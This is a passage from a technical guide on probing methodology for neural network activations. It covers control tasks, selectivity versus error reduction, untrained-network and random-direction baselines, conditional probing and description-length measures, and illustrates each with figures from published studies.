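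Dropout, which restrains a probe by randomly zeroing some of its inputs during training, did not make the hidden-layer probe more selective. Its selectivity was 4.1 with moderate dropout and 4.5 without. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a well-chosen weight penalty did increase selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that keeping training and test accuracy close together, the usual aim of such measures, is not enough to make a probe selective.

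Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows. If every word had a single fixed $d$-dimensional vector, then by Cover's theorem a two-class linear probe could memorise random labels for up to about $2d$ words. Real activations vary with context, which makes memorising harder. But if a probing dataset has only a few hundred distinct words, a linear probe has more than enough capacity to memorise all their labels at any layer where it can identify the word.

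### Selectivity across layers mostly follows word identity

Hewitt and Liang then used the linear probe to compare ELMo's two layers with a recurrent layer that had random, untrained weights and took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
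| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Layer 2's accuracy is only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, which would suggest that training contributed almost nothing, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher.

Real accuracy is close to its ceiling in all three rows and varies by only 0.9 points, while control accuracy varies by 10.5. Layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower and its real accuracy is only 0.6 points lower. Differences in selectivity here come almost entirely from control accuracy, so selectivity tracks how hard it is to read the word's identity from each layer.

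Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 rely less on word identity and more on properties that ELMo computed from context. This is plausible, since these probes tag almost as well with less access to the word. But a layer can also gain selectivity by losing word identity, with no change in how it encodes part of speech. If part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97% while control accuracy fell from 71% to 40%, selectivity would rise by 31 points. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

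Real accuracy affects selectivity more when it is below its ceiling. For dependency edges, the accuracy of a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words) fell from 89.7% on layer 1 to 84.5% on layer 2. Control accuracy fell by nearly as much, from 83.0% to 78.3%, so selectivity hardly changed, going from 6.7 to 6.2. Layer 2 was therefore slightly less selective with this probe, although Hewitt and Liang write that it was more selective with every probe.

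Transformers also tend to lose word identity with depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's lexeme (its dictionary entry, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified the lexeme with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the early layers and did worse with depth. Accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. In English, accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 across the layers, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6. In models like these, selectivity for any property near its accuracy ceiling will tend to rise with depth because the control task gets harder.

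This matters when reading the selectivity curves in Aduah and Meyer (2025), *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a word-type control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and plotted selectivity at every layer of seven models. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off and dipped slightly at the end. They conclude that syntactic information is concentrated in the middle-to-last layers. But their raw accuracies were quite high, so part of the rise may come from word identity fading across the layers. Plotting real and control accuracy as separate curves next to their difference would show whether it does.

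Selectivity by word type is also uninformative about properties that the word determines. Li and Subramani found that selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero at all depths, and concluded that the high accuracy in early layers came mostly from surface correlations. But a word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task is mostly to identify the word. A layer that represented word identity perfectly would allow high accuracy on both the real and control tasks, so its selectivity would also be near zero.

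### Shuffling labels item by item

Many researchers use the term "control task" more loosely. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that the same word always get the same label. If each item gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training applies to new test items, so its expected control accuracy is chance at every layer, however large the probe. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, and its curve has the same shape as the accuracy curve.

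Several recent papers report control accuracy near chance at every layer. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478 across layers, and no layer exceeded 0.53. With 1,000 items, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.016, so these values are consistent with chance. Probes trained on the same activations with real labels, to distinguish full inputs from a "blind" condition, peaked at 0.99 or higher.

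*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studies small networks that track a running quantity, such as the nesting depth of brackets. Neighbouring labels in such a sequence are related, so the control task swaps whole label sequences between inputs instead of shuffling single labels. For bracket depth, predicting from sequence position alone gives an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432 across networks and layers, with no trend from earlier to later layers, while the real probes reached 1.000.

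Subtracting such a control can even add noise. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used the representations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. BERT was slightly more accurate than the older Word2Vec (0.856 against 0.849) but had lower selectivity (0.34 against 0.36). The reversal comes entirely from a two-point difference between their control accuracies, which should both be 0.5.

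A shuffled control is still worth running once to test the procedure. If it beats chance, something has leaked from the test data, for instance because the experimenter chose the layer by its test score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shuffles only the training labels. This checks whether the result depends on the link between activations and labels or could come from label balance and the fitting procedure alone.

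The other use of control tasks is to find the floor of a metric whose chance level is not obvious. (Random directions can do this for a direction that involves no training.) *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-ranked answers. On a task about the colours of objects, probes with a hidden layer scored at least 0.82 in all six models, but the control probes did equally well or better, so these scores are not strong evidence that the models encode the colour. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe that had learned only which colours occur could fit most of them into its ten guesses.

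### Dividing by the control instead of subtracting it

A difference in percentage points is hard to compare across tasks. If control accuracy is 50%, selectivity cannot exceed 50 points, but if it is 10%, the limit is 90. For their regression tasks, Liétard and colleagues instead report the share of the control probe's error that the real probe eliminates:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

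If a probe's accuracy is $a$ on the real task and $c$ on the control task, its selectivity is $a-c$. Dividing this by $1-c$ gives a score, $(a-c)/(1-c)$, that is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better on the real task than on the control. Jiang uses the same formula, with chance accuracy as $c$, to compare tasks with 2, 6 and 11 classes.

Applying error reduction to Hewitt and Liang's figures changes their comparison of layers. With the linear probe, error reduction is 0.903 on ELMo's first layer, 0.902 on the second and 0.848 on the untrained network. Layer 2's advantage disappears, while both trained layers stay ahead of the untrained one. With the large hidden-layer probe, layer 2 keeps its lead, at 0.75 against 0.63 for layer 1. Whether layer 2 is better therefore depends on the probe and on whether the metric uses subtraction or division. The finding that word identity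 is harder to read from layer 2 holds with either probe and either metric.

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides by control accuracy instead of control error, using $(a-c)/c$. This makes scores harder to compare, because the maximum is 1 when control accuracy is 50% and 9 when it is 10%. The paper gives values above 0.5 as an example of scores suggesting that a model uses genuine linguistic patterns. Reaching 0.5 takes 75% accuracy when control accuracy is 50%, but only 15% when it is 10%.

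Division matters most for numerical labels, where even a shuffled control can vary between layers. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 0 for a probe that predicts the average for every item. A regression fitted to random numbers predicts new items worse than that, so its $R^2$ is negative. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) predicted 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from every layer of ten models. When they shuffled the values, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01.

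Subtracting this control moved the peaks of their curves. In the five encoder models, which read text in both directions, 29.66% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network when chosen by raw $R^2$, but only 7.41% were when chosen by selectivity.

A simplified case shows how overfitting distorts both curves. Take an unpenalised regression with $d$ normally distributed inputs and $n$ training items. Overfitting multiplies its expected squared error on new items by $1 + k$, where $k = d/(n-d-1)$, whether the labels are real or shuffled. With 1,024 dimensions and 3,200 training words, about the numbers for these encoders, $k$ is 0.47, so the shuffled control has an $R^2$ of −0.47. Suppose the best possible linear predictor has an $R^2$ of 0.60. The fitted probe then has an error of $0.40 \times 1.47 = 0.59$ and an $R^2$ of 0.41. Its selectivity is $0.41 + 0.47 = 0.88$. Raw $R^2$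 is too low and selectivity is too high, and both depend on how much the probe overfits at that layer. Error reduction is $1 - 0.59/1.47 = 0.60$, the correct value, because the factor of 1.47 cancels.

Tikhomirova and Wulff used a penalty, so the cancellation would only be approximate for their probes. Error reduction is still better than selectivity for a layer-wise curve of $R^2$.

An unusually bad control inflates error reduction. For example, when Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, 0.372, although its error on the real task was the largest. Reports should therefore give the control's error next to the ratio, averaged over several random assignments (Liétard and colleagues used ten).

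### Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, because the random labels have no connection to language. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reported results in *Probing via Prompting* that do not fit this view. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that leaves GPT-2 unchanged but puts a learned sequence of vectors before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They ran all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

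| Method | Trained: real (%) | Trained: control (%) | Selectivity | Random: real (%) | Random: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting is barely more accurate than always answering with the most common tag, which gives 12.58%. Prompting therefore seems to learn the least on its own, yet its selectivity suggests that it is the method most prone to memorising. Li and colleagues explain this contradiction using the last column. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same on both networks, but for prompting it falls from 74.48% to 7.66%.

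The objection is valid if control accuracy is used to measure the probe alone, because a probe can memorise a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from the activations. Prompting may also have had an advantage here, because its prompt repeats the word in question after the sentence.

The objection is weaker when selectivity is used to compare layers, because the probe is the same at every layer and differences in control accuracy must come from the activations. These differences are useful for showing how easily the probe can identify and memorise words at each layer, but they don't measure the real property. Codelength on the same control task also reflects how hard the random labels are to learn.

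### When there is no word to memorise

Some researchers leave out control tasks because their data rule out memorisation. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words that were not in the training set. They argue that a probe that had memorised the count for every training word would perform at chance on the test words. They also argue that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling.

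The first argument is sound. When the training and test sets share no words, Hewitt and Liang's upper limit for control accuracy falls to chance, so a control by word type could only produce another flat line. Splitting the data by word therefore serves the purpose of the control task, but it does not rule out every shortcut. Many words consist of several tokens, and different words can share a token. A probe could memorise that words ending in a certain token tend to contain the letter twice, and apply this to new words. Datta and colleagues reply that the full combination of tokens is always new, but a partial match can be enough to beat chance. Their test on individual tokens rules out this shortcut because its training and test sets share no tokens.

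Labels on whole texts, such as whether a statement is true, usually have no word type to randomise. Aduah and Meyer consider control tasks inapplicable to their news-topic data for this reason. They also found no obvious way to extend control tasks to names that span several words. In both cases, they used networks with random weights as the baseline.

Control tasks can also be used beyond individual words, whenever something the probe can identify recurs in both the training and test data. In a set of true and false statements, this could be the subject, the sentence template or the question that several answers share. The researcher can give all statements about the same subject one random label and see how well a probe learns these labels. If the probe beats chance on this control task, it can memorise subjects, and the researcher should split the data by subject.

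### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapt control tasks to a case in which the recurring feature is a position. They ran two language models on 25 reasoning tasks, once with written-out reasoning and once with a prompt that asked only for the answer (the direct run). They then replaced the activation at the end of the direct run's prompt with an activation from the reasoning. They labelled the inserted activation "recovering" if the direct run then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

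Splitting the data by question prevented a probe from succeeding by memorising questions. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could still beat chance by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning.

The first control gives all activations at the same position one random label, just as all tokens of a word share a tag in Hewitt and Liang's design. It measures how well a probe can identify positions and memorise arbitrary labels for them. The second control shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can learn only which positions succeed more often. Because only 17% of activations in one model and 28% in the other were recovering, Mehrafarin and Konstas compute selectivity from AUC instead of accuracy.

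| Mean over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUC, labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random labels per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against shuffling within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Selectivity against shuffling within positions was above zero for all 50 probes. This is the more relevant of the two results because it compares the probe with how well position predicts success. Assigning random labels by position is a harsher test of what the probe could memorise, and one probe failed it. That probe, for Qwen on questions about causes, had an AUC of 0.524 and a selectivity of −0.021.

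The controls can also reveal differences between tasks with the same AUC. For LLaMA, the probes for multistep arithmetic and for judging sentences about sports both had an AUC of 0.879. After shuffling within positions, the AUC was 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.58 for sports. Position could therefore explain much more of the arithmetic result than of the sports result.

The controls add little to the comparison between layers in Mehrafarin and Konstas, who tested three late layers of each model. In LLaMA, AUC rose from 0.819 to 0.838, while the control that shuffles within positions stayed at 0.551 or 0.552, so selectivity changes across layers in nearly the same way as AUC.

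Each control rules out only the shortcut that it randomises. At the same position, one chain of reasoning may contain a comma and another an intermediate result, and the second may recover the answer more often. A probe that detects the token's identity would then pass both controls. Testing for that would take a third control that assigns one random label to each token type, as in Hewitt and Liang's original design.

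## Compare each layer with the input, an untrained network and random directions

A probe can pass every check for memorisation and still score well for reasons other than what the network learned. The input may already make the label easy to decode, the architecture may make it decodable without any training, or the classes may differ so much that almost any direction separates them. Each explanation needs its own baseline, and a probe can pass one and fail another. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug-like molecules. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52. But probes on an untrained copy of the network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for all eleven properties.

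### Was the label already in the input?

The embedding layer is the cheapest baseline, because a sweep over layers can include it at almost no cost. What it tests depends on how the researcher turns a text into one vector. If the probe reads the average over all $T$ tokens, its score at layer 0 is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,w \cdot e(x_t) + b\,\bigr]$$

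where $e(x_t)$ is the embedding of token $t$. Each token contributes a fixed amount whatever its neighbours are. The probe is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words of a text but not their order.

If the probe reads a single token, layer 0 contains no information about the rest of the text. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that distinguishes tests from real use. They paired each training text with both possible answers, "testing" and "deployment", and took the difference between the two average activations at the answer letter. Half of the items listed the answers in reverse order, so both averages covered the same letters and their difference at layer 0 was exactly zero. This zero follows from the design and doesn't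 rule out that the wording of the texts gives the label away.

For such probes, the researcher should fit a separate classifier to word counts, using the same training and held-out items. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does this on one of its datasets with TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few texts, and requires the probe to beat the TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probe, which had an AUC of 0.816, with two simpler cues, prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). The paper concludes that the probe isn't simply exploiting spurious correlations, but beating two cues one at a time doesn't rule out that the wording as a whole predicts the label.

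Whether a layer outperforms the input can also depend on how the data are split. A S and colleagues compared SynFlowNet's activations with chemical descriptors computed directly from each molecule. With a random split, the descriptors predicted drug-likeness slightly better than the activations. When the test molecules had core structures absent from the training data, the descriptors' $R^2$ fell from 0.612 to 0.568, and the activations' $R^2$ was 0.019 higher than the descriptors'.

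### Sentiment with and without negation

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on two versions of a sentiment task, using activations averaged over tokens from Gemma 3 1B, a language model with 26 layers. In the first version, the probes classified adjectives in fixed templates as positive or negative, and no sentiment word appeared in both the training and the held-out prompts. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there until a slight dip in the deepest layers. The task was easy even with separate vocabularies because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. The curve therefore gives no information about where the model computes sentiment.

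The second version added negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. The label is the exclusive-or of the adjective's polarity and the negation, so neither predicts it alone. Accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73 and 0.88 at layers 1 to 5, and reached 1.000 by layer 8.

A probe on the averaged embeddings cannot classify all four texts correctly. The two positive texts together contain the same words as the two negative ones, so their token contributions add up to the same total, and the probe cannot put both positive texts above zero and both negative texts below it. It can still get three of the four right, for instance by calling every negated text negative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* also notes that 75% accuracy does not require an exclusive-or.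 By that standard, layer 5 is the first layer in Leung's results where the probe's score requires the adjective and the negation to have been combined.

Leung presents the rise as showing where the combined label becomes readable, not which parts of the model combine it. The rise also doesn't show that training was necessary. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the earlier example, where the coordinates $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, two ReLU units are enough to make the label linearly readable, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ is 2 when the coordinates are equal and 0 when they differ. A wide layer with random weights may contain enough similar units by chance. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised this possibility and ran tests on random networks and on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Leung's curve needs the same comparison,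 with an untrained copy of Gemma.

### A control accuracy of 0.27

Leung also trained control probes on shuffled labels. For plain sentiment, selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) peaked at 0.73 at layer 3. Real accuracy there was about 1, so control accuracy must have been about 0.27, or 13 of the 48 held-out items. Chance accuracy is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07 if the 48 items are independent, so the control accuracy is about three standard deviations below chance.

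One shuffle can easily produce such a result. With 144 training prompts, the shuffled labels typically match the real ones on 46% to 54% of items. Sentiment is probably one of the strongest contrasts in these prompts, so if fewer than half the labels match, the probe can learn a partly reversed sentiment direction and misclassify most of the held-out items. Prompts that share a template or a word also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes accuracy vary even more between shuffles.

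Averaged over many shuffles, the control should score at chance, so the peak at layer 3 only marks the layer where this particular shuffle scored lowest. A researcher should run at least 100 shuffles, use the same ones at every layer, and report the mean and spread of their scores.

If the mean itself stays below chance, the split is a likely cause. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports an extreme case with real labels. The data came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, and a random split often put one text in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised held-out accuracy at layer 8 from 0.244 to 0.56. The LessWrong discussion describes a milder version, in which a word occurs equally often in true and false statements overall. If the word occurs more often in true statements in the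 training set, it must occur more often in false ones in the test set.

### The same network with random weights

To test whether the architecture alone is enough, the researcher builds the same network, leaves its weights at their random starting values, and repeats the whole procedure on the same texts and splits. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with recurrent networks. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. (The untrained counterpart of ELMo came similarly close.)

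With 1% of the labelled data, probes on the untrained network did worse than probes on every trained one, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, a probe can identify the neighbouring words from an untrained network's activations and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to predict neighbouring words. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one, so the words remain recoverable after random weights mix them together.

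*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probe scores across all layers of a trained network with those from 100 randomised networks. When probes classified the sentiment of film reviews, they scored far above chance at every layer of BERT, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' scores were distinguishable. The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences, so it could have missed a modest benefit from training.

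In another experiment, the paper predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. This time, the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison tested only what the later layers contribute. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers stayed above that level. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training any part of the network, including the embeddings, contributed anything. Reports should state which weights were random, because the two baselines test different things.

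*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a third version of the untrained baseline when it trains the embeddings along with the probe. It trains the baseline's embeddings too and randomises only the layers between the embeddings and the probe, so both networks have the same number of trainable parameters.

An untrained network's score also varies with the model. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in individual dimensions, untrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679, compared with 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844 after training. The paper attributes the untrained scores being above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers, and Mistral's higher untrained score to its smaller vocabulary. A trained score of 0.70 would be about 0.10 above the untrained score for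 Gemma, but only 0.02 above it for Mistral.

A probe can score about the same on trained and untrained networks even when training has improved the network. SynFlowNet's probe for drug-likeness had an $R^2$ of 0.586, and the untrained copy's had 0.581, yet only the trained network can generate good molecules. A S and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect what training accomplished. They used only one random initialisation. That is enough when the gap is 0.005, but it would not be for a closer decision.

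### Random directions

A third rival explanation is that any direction would have scored well. To test this, the researcher draws a vector with independent normal components, projects the held-out activations onto it, computes AUC, and repeats this many times at each layer. The test is most useful when the probe's direction comes from few examples or from data different from the test data. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of text will usually beat random directions easily.

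Results for random directions vary greatly between datasets. When Heidari and colleagues replaced their evaluation-awareness directions with random ones, AUC stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models. Feng and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.814 at layer 63 on 120 held-out items, and ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102. Sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.053, so some of these directions separated the classes. The probe's AUC is 3.3 standard deviations above the random mean, but this somewhat overstates its lead because Feng and colleagues used the same items to choose the best layer for the probe, not for the random directions.

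Yen's study shows how wide the band can get. Yen used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split short biographies into single claims, a common first step in automatic fact-checking. Each biography contained one altered year, and the instructions invited the model to correct errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen then tested whether probes could separate these two groups of claims after being trained on a different dataset, in which a text contradicts facts the model has learned.

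| Layer | Probe AUC | 97.5th percentile of random directions | Standard deviation over five regenerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.024 |
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.013 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

Of the 21 layers tested, only layer 28 had an AUC above the range containing 95% of random directions. That range was at least 0.6 wide at every layer, and at layer 28 it ran from 0.09 to 0.91. Without the third column, several layers would seem to have a strong signal. Layers 23 and 25 beat probes trained on shuffled labels, so they would have looked meaningful if that had been the only control.

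### Why the band is wide and stability does not help

Sampling noise with 108 and 62 claims would produce a band from about 0.41 to 0.59. The rest of the width must come from the shape of the data. If the activations were equally spread out in all $d$ dimensions, a random direction would have a separation of about

$$d'_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{d'_{\text{best}}}{\sqrt{d}}\; z$$

where $d'_{\text{best}}$ is the separation along the best direction and $z$ is a standard normal variable. An AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.9. With the model's 3,584 dimensions, a band that wide would require a $d'_{\text{best}}$ of about 58, which is absurd.

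Activations usually vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and those few dominate almost any random projection. If the classes also differ along them, $d$ in the formula is effectively the number of these directions. With ten such directions, a $d'_{\text{best}}$ of 3 would be enough. This is realistic here because probes trained directly on the claims had AUCs of at least 0.98, or a $d'$ of at least 2.9. Yen suggests that high-variance directions are responsible but didn't test this.

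The last column of the table is not evidence of signal either. Yen had the model regenerate all the claims five times, and the AUC at each layer barely changed. A fixed random direction would give an equally stable AUC, because the new claims have much the same activations as the old ones. Repeating the training on 20 splits changed the AUC somewhat more, but those splits shared most of their data and so gave similar directions. Small variation between seeds shows that a result is reproducible, but testing whether it is better than an arbitrary direction's result requires measuring how much AUC varies across random directions.

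The result also depends on how the random directions are drawn. Yen compared the probe with 2,000 directions from each of three distributions and corrected for testing 21 layers. Layer 28 remained significant against directions that were equally likely to point anywhere (adjusted p = 0.02) and against directions that followed the covariance of the probe's training activations (adjusted p = 0.01), but not against directions that followed the covariance of the claims' own activations (adjusted p = 0.15). The last test is harder because its directions favour the dimensions in which the claims vary most.

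*SteerCheck* (2026), which audits methods for steering models, also uses three families. One is uniform and another stays within the eight directions of greatest variance. The remaining family suits difference-of-means probes built from $n$ matched pairs. It gives each pair's difference $d_i$ a random sign $\epsilon_i$ and averages the results:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i$$

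This keeps the data and the construction method but breaks the consistent link to the label. One draw can still point partly along the real direction, as a single shuffle can, so the researcher needs many draws.

### Conditional probing: what a layer adds to the input

Subtracting the input's score from a layer's score can mislead when the two contain different information about the label. Suppose the labels are balanced, the word alone determines the label for 90% of tokens, and the other 10% are ambiguous. The input embedding then has 0.9 bits of usable information. A layer that resolves only the ambiguous tokens has 0.1 bits, so the difference is −0.8 bits, even though the layer contains exactly the information the embedding lacks.

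Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give the probe the embedding $B$ and the layer's activation $h_\ell$ side by side, and compare it with a probe that gets zeros in place of the activation:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

If $\mathrm{Perf}$ is the negative log loss, this estimates the conditional usable information

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h_\ell)$$

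In the example, the loss is 0.1 bits with the embedding alone and zero with both, so the layer adds 0.1 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on ELMo, with results in bits:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
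| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the embedding halves the gap between layers 1 and 2, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Most of the information that layer 2 had lost was already in the embedding. This addresses the question that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores left open, since layer 1 still has slightly more usable information about parts of speech. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but conditional probing indicates that the part not available in the embedding persists much deeper.

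The method is of little use when the input alone predicts the label perfectly. On Leung's plain sentiment task, every layer would score about zero however well it represented sentiment. Joining two vectors also doubles the number of weights, so on small datasets the combined probe can overfit and do worse than a probe on the embedding alone. A clearly negative score is a sign of overfitting, which can be reduced by choosing each probe's penalty on validation data.

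### How to show the floor

Each baseline belongs on the plot as a curve of its own, because the floor can change with depth. The embedding and the bag of words give horizontal lines. The untrained networks and random directions each give a mean with a band around it. For a single number per layer, the researcher can divide the excess over the floor by the floor's own spread:

$$z_\ell = \frac{T_\ell - \bar{T}_\ell^{\,\text{null}}}{s_\ell^{\,\text{null}}}$$

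Here $T_\ell$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline's scores there. Feng and colleagues' probe exceeds the random mean by 0.34, and Yen's at layer 28 exceeds 0.5 by 0.48. Measured in standard deviations, however, Feng and colleagues' margin is larger, at 3.3 compared with roughly 2.3 for Yen.

AUC cannot exceed 1, so a wide band is far from normal and a $z$ of 2.3 does not translate into a reliable probability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts instead how many of $B$ baseline draws do at least as well as the probe:

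$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b^{\,\text{null}} \ge T_\ell\,\}}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ draws, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. Feng and colleagues used ten directions, so their p-value could not be below 0.09. Reaching 0.05 after correcting for the 21 layers in Yen's study takes at least 419 draws. That many random directions take little compute, but that many untrained networks take a lot, because each one has to process all the texts again.

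The raw excess should appear next to $z$, because a small gain can produce a large $z$ when the floor has a very small spread. In the final layers of Pythia-160m, the place-name probes scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the randomised networks, but only slightly above those on the embeddings.

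## Measure how much data or probe complexity the score requires

Probes trained on all the available data can score the same at two layers even if one probe needed 100 examples to reach that score and the other needed 10,000. Codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, reflects this difference because it is larger when the probe is harder to learn.

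### How equal accuracy can hide unequal difficulty

Suppose the best direction at each of two layers separates balanced classes by a $d'$ of 3, so the best possible accuracy is 93% at both. The activations vary along $d$ dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within the classes. A difference-of-means direction computed from $m$ examples per class contains sampling noise in every one of those dimensions. With normal scores, its separation on new examples is about

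$$d'_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{d'_{\text{best}}}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(m\,d'^{\,2}_{\text{best}})}}$$

With 50 examples per class, the probe's accuracy is about 89% if $d$ is 100 but 63% if $d$ is 4,096. With 50,000 examples per class, it is 93% in both cases. Given enough data, the probe decodes the label equally well from both layers, but it needs many more examples for the layer whose activations spread over more dimensions.

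Zhang and Bowman exposed such differences by cutting the training data to 1%, and Hewitt and Liang did so by making the probe smaller. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces both manual adjustments with a single quantity, the codelength, and gives two ways to compute it.

### The online code, block by block

Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice then sends the labels in blocks:

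1. She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block.
3. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the cost of the block is its total log loss.
4. Both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last step until Bob has every label.

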